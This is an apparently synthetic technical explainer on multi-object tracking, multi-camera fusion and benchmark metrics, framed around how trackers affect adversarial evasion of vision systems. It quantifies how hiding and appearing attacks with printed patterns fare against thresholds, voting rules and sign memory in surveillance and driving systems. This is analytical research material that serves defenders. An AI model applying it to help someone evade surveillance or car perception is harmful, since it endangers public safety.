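# How Tracking Over Time and Multiple Cameras Affect Evasion of Computer Vision

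## How a vision system follows an object through video and across cameras

Multi-object tracking means finding the objects in a video and keeping track of which is which from one frame to the next. Self-driving cars, surveillance networks and warehouse robots depend on it. Suppose a woman walks along a street past two cameras, A and B, and a parked van hides her for a second and a half on the way. A program that analyses each image separately does not link the woman who went behind the van to the woman who comes out. A tracker has to make that link, usually while the video is still running.

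Tracking affects evasion, which is any attempt to keep a vision system from registering an object correctly. One bad view is enough to fool a program that works on a single image. A tracker also stores information from earlier frames, and perhaps from other cameras, so an evader has to contend with that as well. The stored information can be wrong, which sometimes helps the evader.

### From separate detections to a track

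The usual design is tracking-by-detection, in which a model detects the objects in each frame separately and a further stage links the detections over time. In the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, Adžemović (2025) still counts this as the dominant approach. Most later trackers build on SORT, a minimal version that Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*.

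As the pedestrian enters camera A's view, a neural network draws a box around her, labels it "person" and attaches a confidence score. The box, label and score together make up one detection. SORT keeps only person detections that score above 50%. Tracking accuracy depends heavily on the detector. When Bewley and colleagues replaced an older detector with a better one and left the tracker unchanged, the tracker's accuracy score rose from 15.1 to 34.0.

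The system keeps a record of her across frames, with an identity number, a position and a velocity. That record is the track. To update it, SORT uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, which alternates between predicting and correcting. For the prediction it assumes constant velocity. If the centre of her box was at pixel 400 and has been moving 6 pixels per frame, the filter predicts 406. Suppose the detector then reports 410. In one dimension the correction is

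new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction), with K = p / (p + m),

where p is the uncertainty of the prediction and m is the noise that the engineers assume in the detector's boxes, both expressed as variances. With p and m equal, K is one half and the new estimate is 408. The filter adjusts the velocity in the same way. A small m makes the track follow the detector closely, and a large m makes it stick to its own prediction. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, put the usual range for this noise setting at 0.01 to 10, which leaves a lot of room. In a frame with no detection there is nothing to correct with, so the filter only predicts, and p grows.

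Next comes association, the step that pairs new detections with existing tracks. SORT compares boxes by intersection over union (IoU): the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. *Simple online and real-time tracking with occlusion handling* (2021) writes it as

IoU = I / (A_D + A_T − I),

with A_D and A_T for the areas of the detected box and the track's box, and I for their overlap. Two boxes of 50 by 150 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 6,000 of 9,000 pixels, an IoU of 0.67. Shift one by 50 pixels and the IoU is zero. Somebody walking at a normal pace covers about 5 centimetres between frames at 30 frames per second, so successive boxes nearly coincide.

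Matching predictions to detections is harder when people are close together. Suppose a pedestrian's predicted box overlaps detection 1 by 0.8 and detection 2 by 0.7, while the predicted box of a man close behind her overlaps them by 0.6 and 0.3. Choosing the best single pair first matches her to detection 1 and leaves him with detection 2, for a total overlap of 1.1. The opposite pairing totals 1.3. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total without trying every combination, and SORT then discards any pair whose overlap is below a minimum. The matching with the highest total can still be wrong. Some trackers compare more than overlap. *Online and Real-Time Tracking in a Surveillance Scenario* (2021) combines it with the distance between the boxes and a measure of visual similarity.

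Matching can leave detections without a track and tracks without a detection, and the system handles these using two thresholds. It creates a track only after detecting an object in H consecutive frames, which filters out momentary false alarms. It deletes a track after R consecutive frames without a matching detection, so a momentary miss doesn't end the track. Jia and colleagues named H the "hit count" and R the "reserved age", and their setting of H = 6 and R = 60 is the most commonly cited for video at 30 frames per second.

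*Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) set the starting threshold to 0.2 times the frame rate and the ending threshold to 2 times, because these values scored well on the training videos of a single pedestrian benchmark, MOT16. Other trackers use very different thresholds. SORT's usual probation is 3 frames, and it drops a track after one miss. Its extension Deep SORT, described in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017), keeps the 3-frame probation but allows 30 misses.

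| Tracker | H (frames) | R (frames) | R in seconds at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Deep SORT | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' tracker | 6 | 60 | 2 |

Jia and colleagues add that real deployments tend to use values smaller than 6 for H and 60 for R. These two numbers are therefore best treated as a convention, but the choice of H and R matters because it determines how many frames in a row an evader has to fool the detector.

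The van causes an occlusion, the partial or complete hiding of an object behind something else, that lasts 45 frames. SORT deletes the pedestrian's track at once and gives her a new identity when she reappears. Deep SORT deletes the track after 30 frames. With R = 60 the track survives, but the system can still lose her. If she stops behind the van to read a message, the filter keeps predicting a steady walk, and after a second and a half the predicted position is about two metres too far along. Her new box no longer overlaps the predicted one, so the system starts a second track for her, while the old track continues along the pavement until it reaches the 60-frame limit.

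Partial occlusion is easier for a tracker to handle. As the van begins to cover her, the detector's confidence drops, and SORT would discard the weak detections. ByteTrack, a 2022 tracker that Adžemović describes as the modern counterpart of SORT, matches confident detections first, then tries to match the weak ones to active tracks that are still unmatched. It matches the weak ones by position alone, because appearance is unreliable when a person is half covered. An evader who only lowers the detector's confidence may therefore fail to break the track.

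### Appearance, and trackers that work differently

When a pedestrian disappears from view and someone later appears, a tracker can't tell from position alone whether they are the same person. Many trackers therefore also use a re-identification feature, a vector that a neural network computes from the pixels inside the box. The network is trained to produce similar vectors for two pictures of the same person. Wojke and colleagues trained the network for their tracker, Deep SORT, on more than 1.1 million images of 1,261 pedestrians. Each vector has 128 numbers and is scaled to length one. Deep SORT compares two vectors by cosine distance, which is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for unrelated ones. Each track stores its 100 most recent vectors. When the pedestrian reappears, Deep SORT takes the smallest distance between the new vector and any stored one, and uses the Kalman prediction only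 to rule out matches that are implausibly far away.

On MOT16, this cut identity switches, errors in which a tracked object receives a different identity number, from 1,423 to 781. Appearance may not account for the whole drop, because Deep SORT also kept lost tracks for 30 frames, while SORT kept them for one. The longer retention raised false detections from 8,698 to 12,852. Wojke and colleagues found that most of these were stray detections of fixed scenery, which the tracker joined into stable tracks. For a later tracker, Adžemović reports that re-identification features added only 0.4 points to a combined score for detection and association on a benchmark of walking pedestrians. They added up to 5.2 points for another tracker on videos of dancers. The dancers often wear similar costumes, but appearance presumably still helped because their movements are hard to predict.

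Deep SORT measures the distance between a track and a detection in standard deviations of the prediction. The prediction for a long-lost track is very uncertain, so almost any detection counts as close to it, and the tracker can assign it a detection that belongs to someone the camera saw a moment ago. Wojke and colleagues countered this by matching the most recently seen tracks first.

Some trackers detect objects and link them across frames in one operation. In MOTR and its successors, a neural network carries forward a learned vector for each object, called a track query. The network uses the query and the new frame to find the object again, then updates the query. *TAQ-MOTR* (2026) lists these query-propagation trackers alongside tracking-by-detection and a newer approach in which the network detects objects first and then predicts an identity number for each. In query propagation, a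 bad update in one frame passes into later frames and can disturb the object's identity there. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) tries to correct this weakness. In Adžemović's comparison, query-propagation trackers did better than tracking-by-detection on footage of dancers but worse in dense crowds, and they ran too slowly for most real-time uses.

A single-object tracker needs only one box, given in the first frame. It builds a template of what is inside the box and searches each new frame for the best match, usually updating the template along the way. It works without any model of what a person is, which makes it easy to mislead. Zhu and colleagues note that such trackers tend to drift when something covers the target or a similar object comes near, and that they can follow a false alarm on the background for a long time with a high score.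 Their own system runs a single-object tracker on each person in most frames, checks the result against the detector's boxes, and switches to association when the match becomes unreliable.

### Adding the second camera

If camera B's view overlaps with camera A's, it may show the pavement behind the van, so that the pedestrian is always visible to at least one camera. If camera B covers the next street instead, neither camera sees her for a while, and the system has to recognise her when she arrives. *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (Munsif, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) treats tracking across views and re-identification as separate components for roughly this reason, and uses re-identification to carry identities between cameras whose views don't overlap.

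Designers also have to choose when to combine data from the cameras. In decision fusion, the system detects objects in each camera's view separately, then merges the results. It can match the boxes by appearance alone, but *A Unified 3D Object Perception Framework for Real-Time Outside-In Multi-Camera Systems* (Wang, Pusegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as highly sensitive to occlusion and dependent on large overlaps between camera views. It can also project every box onto a shared map of the ground, where two boxes that land on the same spot probably show the same person. This projection is only as accurate as the measurements of each camera's position and direction.

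Feature fusion combines the internal image features from all cameras before any detection. *EarlyBird* (Teepe, Wolters and colleagues, 2023) projects these features onto the ground plane and detects each pedestrian once, as if from above. This removes the need to match boxes between cameras, so only the linking over time remains. In principle, faint evidence from two views can add up to a detection that neither view would support alone. However, Wang and colleagues observe that many such models perform poorly with large camera networks or in cluttered interiors.

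When Wang and colleagues' system computes the appearance vector, it weights each view by how much of the object is visible. If the van leaves a tenth of the pedestrian visible to camera A and nine tenths visible to camera B, camera B's features count nine times as much. The network learns these weights from the visible share of the object's bounding box. Views of someone in plain sight wearing a misleading pattern would presumably still get full weight.

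Handing an identity from one camera to another is easiest to follow in the overlapping case. Hernandez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time*, run a separate tracker on each camera and let the trackers exchange messages. Each one turns its boxes into positions on the ground by treating a person as an upright cylinder, 1.65 metres tall. When a box is too short for the cylinder, the system assumes that something covers the legs and lines up the heads instead. It then compares the paths that two cameras have recorded, using the score

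S = 1 / (1 + d),

where d is the root-mean-square distance between the paths over the frames they share. Paths a quarter of a metre apart score 0.8, and paths a metre apart score 0.5. Above a set threshold, the system treats them as one person and keeps the older identity number. It repeats the comparison for a short time after a track begins, because two cameras may start tracking the same person almost at once. It also rechecks existing links, since people who walk close together can produce a false match.

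Hernandez and colleagues give the status "quasi-active" to a person whom one camera has lost but another still confirms. Camera A's track of the pedestrian can therefore stay open while she is behind the van, because camera B still has her in view.

When two cameras' views do not overlap, the cameras never see an object at the same time, so the system cannot match the object's paths by comparing them. It relies instead on the re-identification feature, which describes the object's appearance, and on a camera-link model, which records which cameras cover neighbouring areas. A pedestrian who takes off her coat between the two views may unintentionally prevent the system from matching her by appearance.

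### Four ways to get the pedestrian wrong

The simplest failure is a miss, such as when a pedestrian is present but the system detects nobody. An attempt to cause a miss is called a hiding attack. How long the miss lasts matters a good deal, and Adžemović distinguishes between an object missed in one frame and an object that goes unrecognised throughout the video.

The system may instead find her and follow her but give her the wrong class, such as "bicycle". Scores computed separately for each class don't reveal this kind of error, because a tracker that assigns the wrong label gets no credit for good boxes and correct links. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (2022) presents a measure, TETA, that scores the parts separately, and *OCTrack* (2024) gives its formula as the unweighted average of localisation, classification and association accuracy. A tracker that scores 0.9 on localisation,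 0.9 on association and 0 on classification gets 0.6.

The system may also give her another object's identity. If the man close behind her takes over her number as they pass the van, the system still reports two people in the right places, but each history is now attached to the wrong person. *MOTChallenge* (2020), the paper behind a widely used set of benchmarks, counts a switch whenever the track matched to a person differs from the last one matched to that person, so a new number also counts.

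Finally, the system may report an object where nothing exists, which is the aim of an appearing attack. These failures can also occur together. When the pedestrian stops behind the van, her old track keeps moving without her and becomes a false report. After she comes out, the system omits her from its output until it has detected her H times, and then reports her under a new number.

A tracker can follow a person or object without identifying them, because the identity number it assigns is only a label inside the system. Suppose a tracker detects a pedestrian in all 300 frames where she is visible but changes her number halfway through. The common accuracy score MOTA adds up misses, false detections and identity switches, divides the total by the number of ground-truth detections and subtracts the result from one. With one switch as the only error, MOTA is 99.7%. IDF1, which measures how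 much of the time the identity is right, is 50%. *CAN* (2018) attributes the appeal of identity measures to users who want to know "who is where at all times". *MOTChallenge* counts identity switches, but its rules treat a person who leaves the camera's view and comes back as a new target, so a tracker gets no credit for recognising her.

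## What probability theory says about repeated looks

A tracker with R = 60 loses an evader only after the detector misses them for 60 frames in a row. The chance of this depends on how often the detector misses them in a single frame and on whether the misses tend to cluster. Attack papers that report an average over frames leave out the clustering.

### If the looks are independent

Call one frame from one camera a look, and let p be the chance that the evader gets through a look undetected. Looks are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the others. The chances then multiply, so

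P(evading all n looks) = p^n.

At p = 0.7 this is 34% for three looks and 2.8% for ten. For the 60 frames of the tracker above, even a very reliable attack is in trouble:

| Per-frame success rate | Chance of succeeding in a given 60 frames | Average wait for the first run of 60, at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 5% | 14 seconds |
| 98% | 30% | 3.9 seconds |
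| 99% | 55% | 2.8 seconds |

The middle column covers a single two-second stretch. An evader who stays in view longer gets more attempts, because a new run can start after every failure. The last column gives the average wait for a complete run, which is (p^−R − 1) / (1 − p) frames. An attack that works on 95% of frames is unlikely to succeed in any given two seconds. Somebody loitering in front of a surveillance camera may only have to wait about 15 seconds for it to succeed, but a parked car isn't in a passing automated vehicle's view for that long.

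An attack on the detector alone is often said to need a 98% success rate to defeat a tracker. The figure comes from Jia and colleagues, who divided 59 by 60 and put the requirement at over 98.3%. (Their experiment, on recorded driving video, is covered in "Digital attacks on trackers in recorded video".) One failure resets the tracker's count, so a pattern that fools the detector in 59 of 60 frames is not enough, and more than 59 successes in 60 frames means all 60. The fraction is easy to misread as the rate at which an attack starts to work. An attack with a long-run success rate of 59/60 fools the detector in every one of a given 60 frames about 36% of the time. The result is similar for any large R, since (1 − 1/R)^R is close to 1/e, or 37%. For an even chance the evader needs a success rate of 98.9% per frame, and for a 90% chance 99.8%.

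Jia and colleagues also write that a 98% rate "is not enough", which is correct if the aim is guaranteed success. But the required rate falls quickly as R decreases. They also tested R = 5, where an attack that works on 95% of frames succeeds on every frame of a given five-frame run 77% of the time. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames, also about 98%, has failed, and answers that a miss counts only if it could lead to a safety incident.

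All of this assumes that the track already exists. An evader who does not yet have a track is in a far better position, because the tracker needs an unbroken run of detections to start one. With H = 6 and p = 0.7, it needs six detections in a row at 30% each, which takes 65 seconds on average. If the same evader had a track, misses alone would take nearly seven years on average to delete it at R = 60. With H = 3, the average wait for a new track drops to under two seconds. A high H therefore helps anyone who enters the scene already wearing a working pattern.

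A defence that must flag every one of n frames also succeeds with probability only p^n, if it flags each frame independently with probability p. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) accepts the argument that only attacks lasting longer than R matter, and bases an alarm on it. The method runs the detector on each frame and on a slightly degraded copy, and treats a large difference between the outputs as suspicious. It then multiplies the results for successive frames, so one clean-looking frame cancels the alarm. If such a test flagged 90% of attacked frames independently, it would flag 60 in a row only 0.2% of the time. Requiring 45 suspicious frames out of 60 would catch nearly every such attack, but would cause more false alarms.

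### When the looks share a cause

Now suppose that an attack works on 70% of frames on average, but unevenly. In 60% of encounters the light suits the printed pattern and the attack always works. In the other 40% it works on a quarter of the frames. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, as before. The chance of getting through ten looks is

0.6 × 1^10 + 0.4 × 0.25^10 ≈ 0.60.

Under independence, the chance of evasion was 2.8%. Here, extra looks help in the bad encounters, but almost all of the benefit comes early. The overall chance of evasion is 62.5% after two looks and 60.6% after three. After that, nearly all the remaining evaders are ones the system never detects. A reported evasion rate of "70% of frames" is consistent with either situation.

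If an attack's success rate p differs between encounters, and looks within an encounter are otherwise independent, the average of p^n is never smaller than the nth power of the average p (Jensen's inequality). Using the average rate to calculate p^n therefore makes the defence look stronger than it is. Variation within an encounter has the opposite effect. If an attack always works on one look and works 40% of the time on the next, the average is again 70%, but the chance of passing both is 40% instead of 49%. Such variation can be large. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured one attack that hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres.

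Evasion attempts in successive frames are likely to succeed or fail together because the evader wears the same pattern in every frame and the same model processes them all. The model also tends to produce similar outputs for nearly identical images. Light usually changes over minutes, and a walking pedestrian's angle to the camera barely changes in a thirtieth of a second. A second camera changes the angle and sometimes the light, but if it runs the same model, both views still share the pattern and the model. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* makes a similar point about vehicles, that sensors with overlapping fields of view may be redundant without being independent.

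Multiple cameras can also detect an evader more often than they would if their results were independent. If one camera faces the printed front of a jacket and another faces the plain back, the evader's success at one tends to go with failure at the other. When an attack beats each of two cameras 70% of the time, the chance that it beats both can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. With four such cameras, the chance that it beats all of them can be anywhere from 0 to 70%. Narrowing these ranges requires testing the cameras together, because the single-camera rates don't show how often the attack beats them all at once.

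Detectors can miss an object for several frames in a row even when nobody is attacking, and a tracker that treats those misses as independent drops the object too early. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a distant car that a laser-based detector found, lost for three frames and found again, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb the laser light. Suppose the tracker's estimate that the car exists starts at 99.9%, and the detector misses a car 5% of the time. If misses are independent, three in a row have a 1 in 8,000 chance, which is lower than the 1 in 1,000 chance that the car isn't there, so the estimate drops to 11%. Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden state, detectable or undetectable, that tends to carry over from one frame to the next. With that change, the same three misses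 leave the estimate at 87.5%.

How much this matters in practice depends on the footage. On ten driving scenes with 281 vehicles, allowing for persistent misses raised the accuracy of Motro and Ghosh's tracker by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, depending on the detector, while allowing for persistent false alarms raised it by 5 to 14 points. Long unexplained misses were apparently uncommon in these scenes, which contained no adversarial patterns.

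But persistent misses, even if rare, can account for most of the risk in a safety calculation. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often a laser-based detector would lose a stopped car ahead for long enough to cause a crash. The tracker runs at ten frames per second and drops a car after nine missed frames. In the worst case, another five frames without braking lead to a collision, so a crash becomes possible at 14 misses, during an approach of at most 55 frames. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test frames, and the paper raises this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000.

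Salay and colleagues concede that misses in different frames are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one car in a thousand is like that, the single-frame miss rate hardly changes, but the chance of a dangerous run of misses rises to more than 1 in 1,000, nearly ninety times the figure calculated by assuming independence. An adversarial pattern deliberately makes an object unusual.

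A small share of conditions can account for most of the risk. Salay and colleagues weight the result for each condition by how often the condition occurs. Crowded scenes, which they defined as having more than ten objects within 40 metres, made up about 4% of the data but contributed 89% of the total risk. Part of that contribution is an artefact of having only 67 crowded test frames. The measured miss rate in crowded scenes was 4.5%, lower than in ordinary scenes, but the allowance for sampling error raised it to 11%.

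One way to express the loss from shared causes is an effective number of independent looks: how many independent looks would give the same chance of evasion. If E is the real chance of evading all n looks, the effective number is

n_eff = ln E / ln p.

In the example with two kinds of encounter, the effective number of independent looks is ln 0.6 / ln 0.7, or about 1.4, whether the evader passes through ten frames or ten thousand. A related formula from statistics, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), measures the information in an average of n looks, where ρ is the correlation between two looks in the same encounter. Here ρ is 0.64, so ten looks count as about 1.5 independent ones.

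Another approach is to limit the dependence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) requires only that sensor errors be "one side c-approximate independent", meaning that two sensors may fail together up to c times as often as independence would predict. It applies the condition separately to misses and to ghost detections. In the example above, c would have to be about 1.3 for two looks, but the same ratio for ten looks is 21. A bound that is close to 1 for a pair of sensors may therefore greatly understate the effect of dependence over a sequence.

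The effective number also determines how strong a test's evidence is. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined whether laser-based car detectors kept false detections under a set limit when the distance, weather or dataset changed. When they counted every frame as independent evidence, 168 of 240 comparisons were conclusive. Consecutive frames in one of their datasets were half a second apart and showed the same objects from nearly the same position, so they also counted each continuous recording as one unit. Only 5 of the 240 comparisons were then conclusive.

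Attack experiments have the same problem. Three thousand frames from ten walks past a camera are closer to ten trials than to three thousand. Patel and Jung give a lower bound on how many independent trials, all without a failure, can show that a failure rate is below α with error probability δ:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of evaders, a tester would need at least 299 independent encounters without a miss.

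### How many cameras should have to agree

Several cameras that see an object at the same moment give the system a choice. It can accept a detection from any one of them, or wait until at least k of the n agree. If the cameras are independent and the evader beats each with probability p, the evader gets through whenever fewer than k cameras detect them:

P(evasion) = sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(n, j) × (1 − p)^j × p^(n − j),

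where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cameras out of n. Take four cameras, with p = 0.7 and a 5% chance that each camera reports somebody when nobody is there. The table also gives the evasion rate for the uneven attack described earlier, which beats every camera in 60% of encounters and beats each camera a quarter of the time in the rest.

| Detections required | Evasion, independent cameras | Evasion, uneven attack | False alarms, independent cameras |
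|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 24% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 of 4 | 65% | 62% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 92% | 70% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 99% | 87% | 0.0006% |

If the cameras are independent, accepting any one detection is by far the best rule against evasion, but it nearly quadruples a single camera's false alarms. Requiring two detections brings false alarms below the single-camera rate, but it lets through almost as many evaders as a single camera, which would miss 70% of them.

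Against the uneven attack, however, requiring two detections instead of one raises evasion by only two percentage points, because the extra cameras were contributing so little. False alarms still fall from 19% to 1.4%. Designers who don't know how correlated the misses are can't tell which of these trade-offs they face.

False alarms may also share causes. Motro and Ghosh show a case in which a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together made a detector report a vehicle over several frames. The false detection disappeared as the viewing angle changed, so cameras at well-separated angles would probably share such errors less often than cameras mounted side by side.

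Carmakers use voting rules of this kind. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, set out the method behind BMW's system for driving in motorway traffic jams, and illustrate it with a car that brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. If the sensors miss with probabilities p_1, p_2 and p_3, the vote fails with probability

p_1 p_2 + p_1 p_3 + p_2 p_3 − 2 p_1 p_2 p_3.

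In one example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively in 1,000 encounters. After an allowance for the limited data, the formula gives a system failure rate of about 1 in 90,000. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, so knowing the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. Suppose something defeats all three at once in 1 encounter out of 10,000. The failure rate is then about ten times the calculated one, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Werling and colleagues therefore ask engineers to model any influence that acts on several sensors, even a weak one. Rain is one of their examples of dependence, since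 it shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. Independence is harder to justify for four cameras that run the same model than for three different types of sensor.

Occlusion reduces the number of cameras that can detect an object. With four independent cameras and a rule that accepts any detection, evasion is 24% if all four can see the object, 34% if three can, 49% if two can and 70% if only one can. If the rule always requires two detections, the figures are 65%, 78%, 91% and 100%. Blocked cameras still produce false alarms from the scenery they do see, so the system gets false alarms from all four cameras even when only one or two can detect the object. The system could require fewer detections when it knows that a view is blocked, but then it has to estimate visibility correctly.

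If something blocks each view with probability b, independently of the others, the chance of evading n cameras under the any-detection rule becomes

[b + (1 − b)p]^n.

With b = 0.5, the chance of evading all four cameras is 52%. If a single obstacle, such as a lorry, blocks either all four views or none, the chance is 62%. Spreading the cameras out helps in this case, even if it doesn't make the pattern less effective.

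### Systems that remember a single detection

Wang and colleagues found that some commercial cars, once they had detected a traffic sign, stored the detection until they had driven past the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed all the way along the approach, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas. Let d be the distance at which the car would normally detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest time it needs to commit a sign to memory. The approach then contains m = d / (vt) chances to remember. Researchers usually measure an attack over n distance segments, which needn't match those chances. If h_i is the hiding attack's per-frame success rate in segment i, and a_i is the appearing attack's, then

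SysHA = (h_1 × h_2 × … × h_n)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − a_1) × (1 − a_2) × … × (1 − a_n)]^(m/n).

SysHA estimates how often the sign stays hidden for the whole approach, and SysAA estimates how often a false sign gets into memory. With five segments, five chances to remember a false sign, and a 50% success rate at each, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack succeeds 96.9% of the time. Averaging over frames would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

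Wang and colleagues also prove that if the two attacks have equal rates in every segment, SysAA is at least as large as SysHA, so hiding is never easier than appearing. They prove this by adding up every combination of successful and failed segments, which is exact only when m = n. A shorter argument covers every approach that lasts at least as long as the memory time, so that m ≥ 1. Let G and F be the geometric means of the success and failure rates. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, and the average success and failure rates add up to 1, so G + F ≤ 1. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power m ≥ 1 can't increase it, so G^m + F^m ≤ 1. Since SysHA is G^m and SysAA is 1 − F^m, SysAA ≥ SysHA.

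The product form again assumes independence, this time between segments of the approach. Suppose a pattern works throughout the approach on half of all car models and never on the other half. The success rate in each segment is still 50%, but hiding and appearing now both succeed 50% of the time, so the gap between 3.1% and 96.9% disappears. Dependence between segments can change the size of the gap, but hiding can't succeed more often than appearing, because an attack that succeeds in every segment has also succeeded in at least one.

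The result is also very sensitive to t, because the formulas count all the frames within one memory time as a single look. Over a 30-metre approach at 30 miles per hour, a hiding attack that works on 90% of frames at every distance has a SysHA of 79% if the car needs a full second to remember a sign, but about 1% if one frame at 20 frames per second is enough. Wang and colleagues knew that one second was enough for the cars they tested, but not the true value of t. They therefore averaged over memory times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three common speeds, then used the averages to re-score published attacks. The results are under "From simulated driving to commercial cars".

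## Occlusion and identity switches in single-camera benchmarks

Trackers lose people and mix them up even in footage where nobody is trying to hide. These errors limit how much tracking can help against an evader, because a tracker that loses someone who happens to stop behind a van will also lose someone who stops there on purpose. Researchers measure the errors on public benchmarks, which are sets of videos where annotators have drawn a box around each person and given them a fixed identity number.

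### Scoring detection and identity separately

With FN for missed boxes, FP for false boxes, IDSW for identity switches and G for the number of labelled boxes, the formula for MOTA is

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / G

A switch costs as much as one missed box, however long the wrong number lasts. IDF1 takes the whole video into account. It pairs each person with at most one track, choosing the pairs that give the highest score. IDTP is the number of boxes on which a person and their paired track coincide, IDFN the number of remaining labelled boxes and IDFP the number of remaining predicted ones:

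IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argued that MOTA gives too much weight to detection and IDF1 too much to identity. Their own score, HOTA, combines a detection part and an association part:

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

AssA = the average, over all correct boxes, of TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

TP is the number of correct boxes. For each correct box, TPA counts the correct boxes with the same person and track number. FNA counts that person's other labelled boxes, which the tracker missed or gave a different number. FPA counts the track's other boxes, which matched another person or no one. The published score averages HOTA over 19 thresholds for how closely a predicted box must fit the labelled one.

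Suppose a woman and a man are both in view for 100 frames, and the detector misses both for ten frames in the middle as they pass a van. It makes no other errors, and its boxes fit perfectly. When the two reappear, the tracker can do one of three things:

| After the gap | Identity switches | MOTA | IDF1 | DetA | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their old numbers | 0 | 90.0 | 94.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
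| Both get new numbers | 2 | 89.0 | 47.4 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 63.6 |
| They swap numbers | 2 | 89.0 | 47.4 | 90.0 | 31.0 | 52.8 |

MOTA barely changes, and IDF1 halves whether the tracker gives the two people new numbers or swaps their existing ones. Only AssA, and therefore HOTA, is lower for the swap. That seems right for surveillance, since a guard who follows the woman's number after a swap ends up following the man.

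Real trackers show the same pattern. In *DanceTrack*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) ran several linking methods on the output of a single detector. Linking boxes by overlap alone and OC-SORT, a more elaborate method described below, both scored 87.3 on MOTA. Their DetA scores were nearly equal, at 79.6 and 79.8. But IDF1 was 36.8 with overlap alone and 51.6 with OC-SORT, and AssA was 25.3 and 35.3.

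The raw count of identity switches can be misleading, because a tracker that follows fewer objects has fewer chances to confuse them. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compared its linking method with SORT on BDD100K, a large set of driving videos. ByteTrack's MOTA, averaged over object classes, was 39.4, compared with 30.9 for SORT, but it made 27,902 switches, compared with SORT's 10,067. In tests on dance videos in *DOA-SORT* (2026), ByteTrack made fewer switches than the paper's own tracker but scored 9 points lower on AssA.

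How much identity errors matter depends on the application. Luiten and colleagues point out that a driver-assistance system has to detect every pedestrian but may still work if it mixes up their identities, while crowd analysis requires an accurate path for each person.

### Pedestrians, crowds and dancers

Researchers test most recent trackers on MOT17, MOT20 and DanceTrack. MOT17 shows pedestrians in streets and shopping centres. According to *MOTChallenge*, it reuses the videos of its predecessor, MOT16, with more precise labels. *MOT20* (Dendorfer, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2020) added eight videos of very dense crowds. DanceTrack mostly shows group dances, where people wear similar or identical clothes and keep crossing in front of one another. Sun and colleagues built it because they thought distinctive clothing and regular movement had made the older benchmarks too easy. The density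 figures below are from *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) and describe the training videos.

| | MOT17 | MOT20 | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 14 | 8 | 100 |
| Total length | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 88 minutes |
| People per image | 21 | 127 | 8 |
| Neighbours overlapping each person's box | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Clothing | distinctive | distinctive | similar |
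| Movement | mostly straight | mostly straight | irregular |

The dancers change places more often than MOT17's pedestrians do. They aren't unusually fast, since each dancer's box overlaps the same dancer's box in the next frame about as much as a pedestrian's does in MOT17.

To find the source of the errors, Sun and colleagues gave the linking methods the annotators' boxes, so that detection was close to perfect. Linking by overlap alone then reached an AssA of 97.3 on MOT17 but only 53.6 on DanceTrack. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because MOT17's boxes cover the whole body even when something hides it, while DanceTrack's annotators left out anyone who was completely hidden. Still, for ordinary pedestrians, most identity errors seem to start with a missing or misplaced box. This would weaken the defence, because a hiding attack produces missing boxes.

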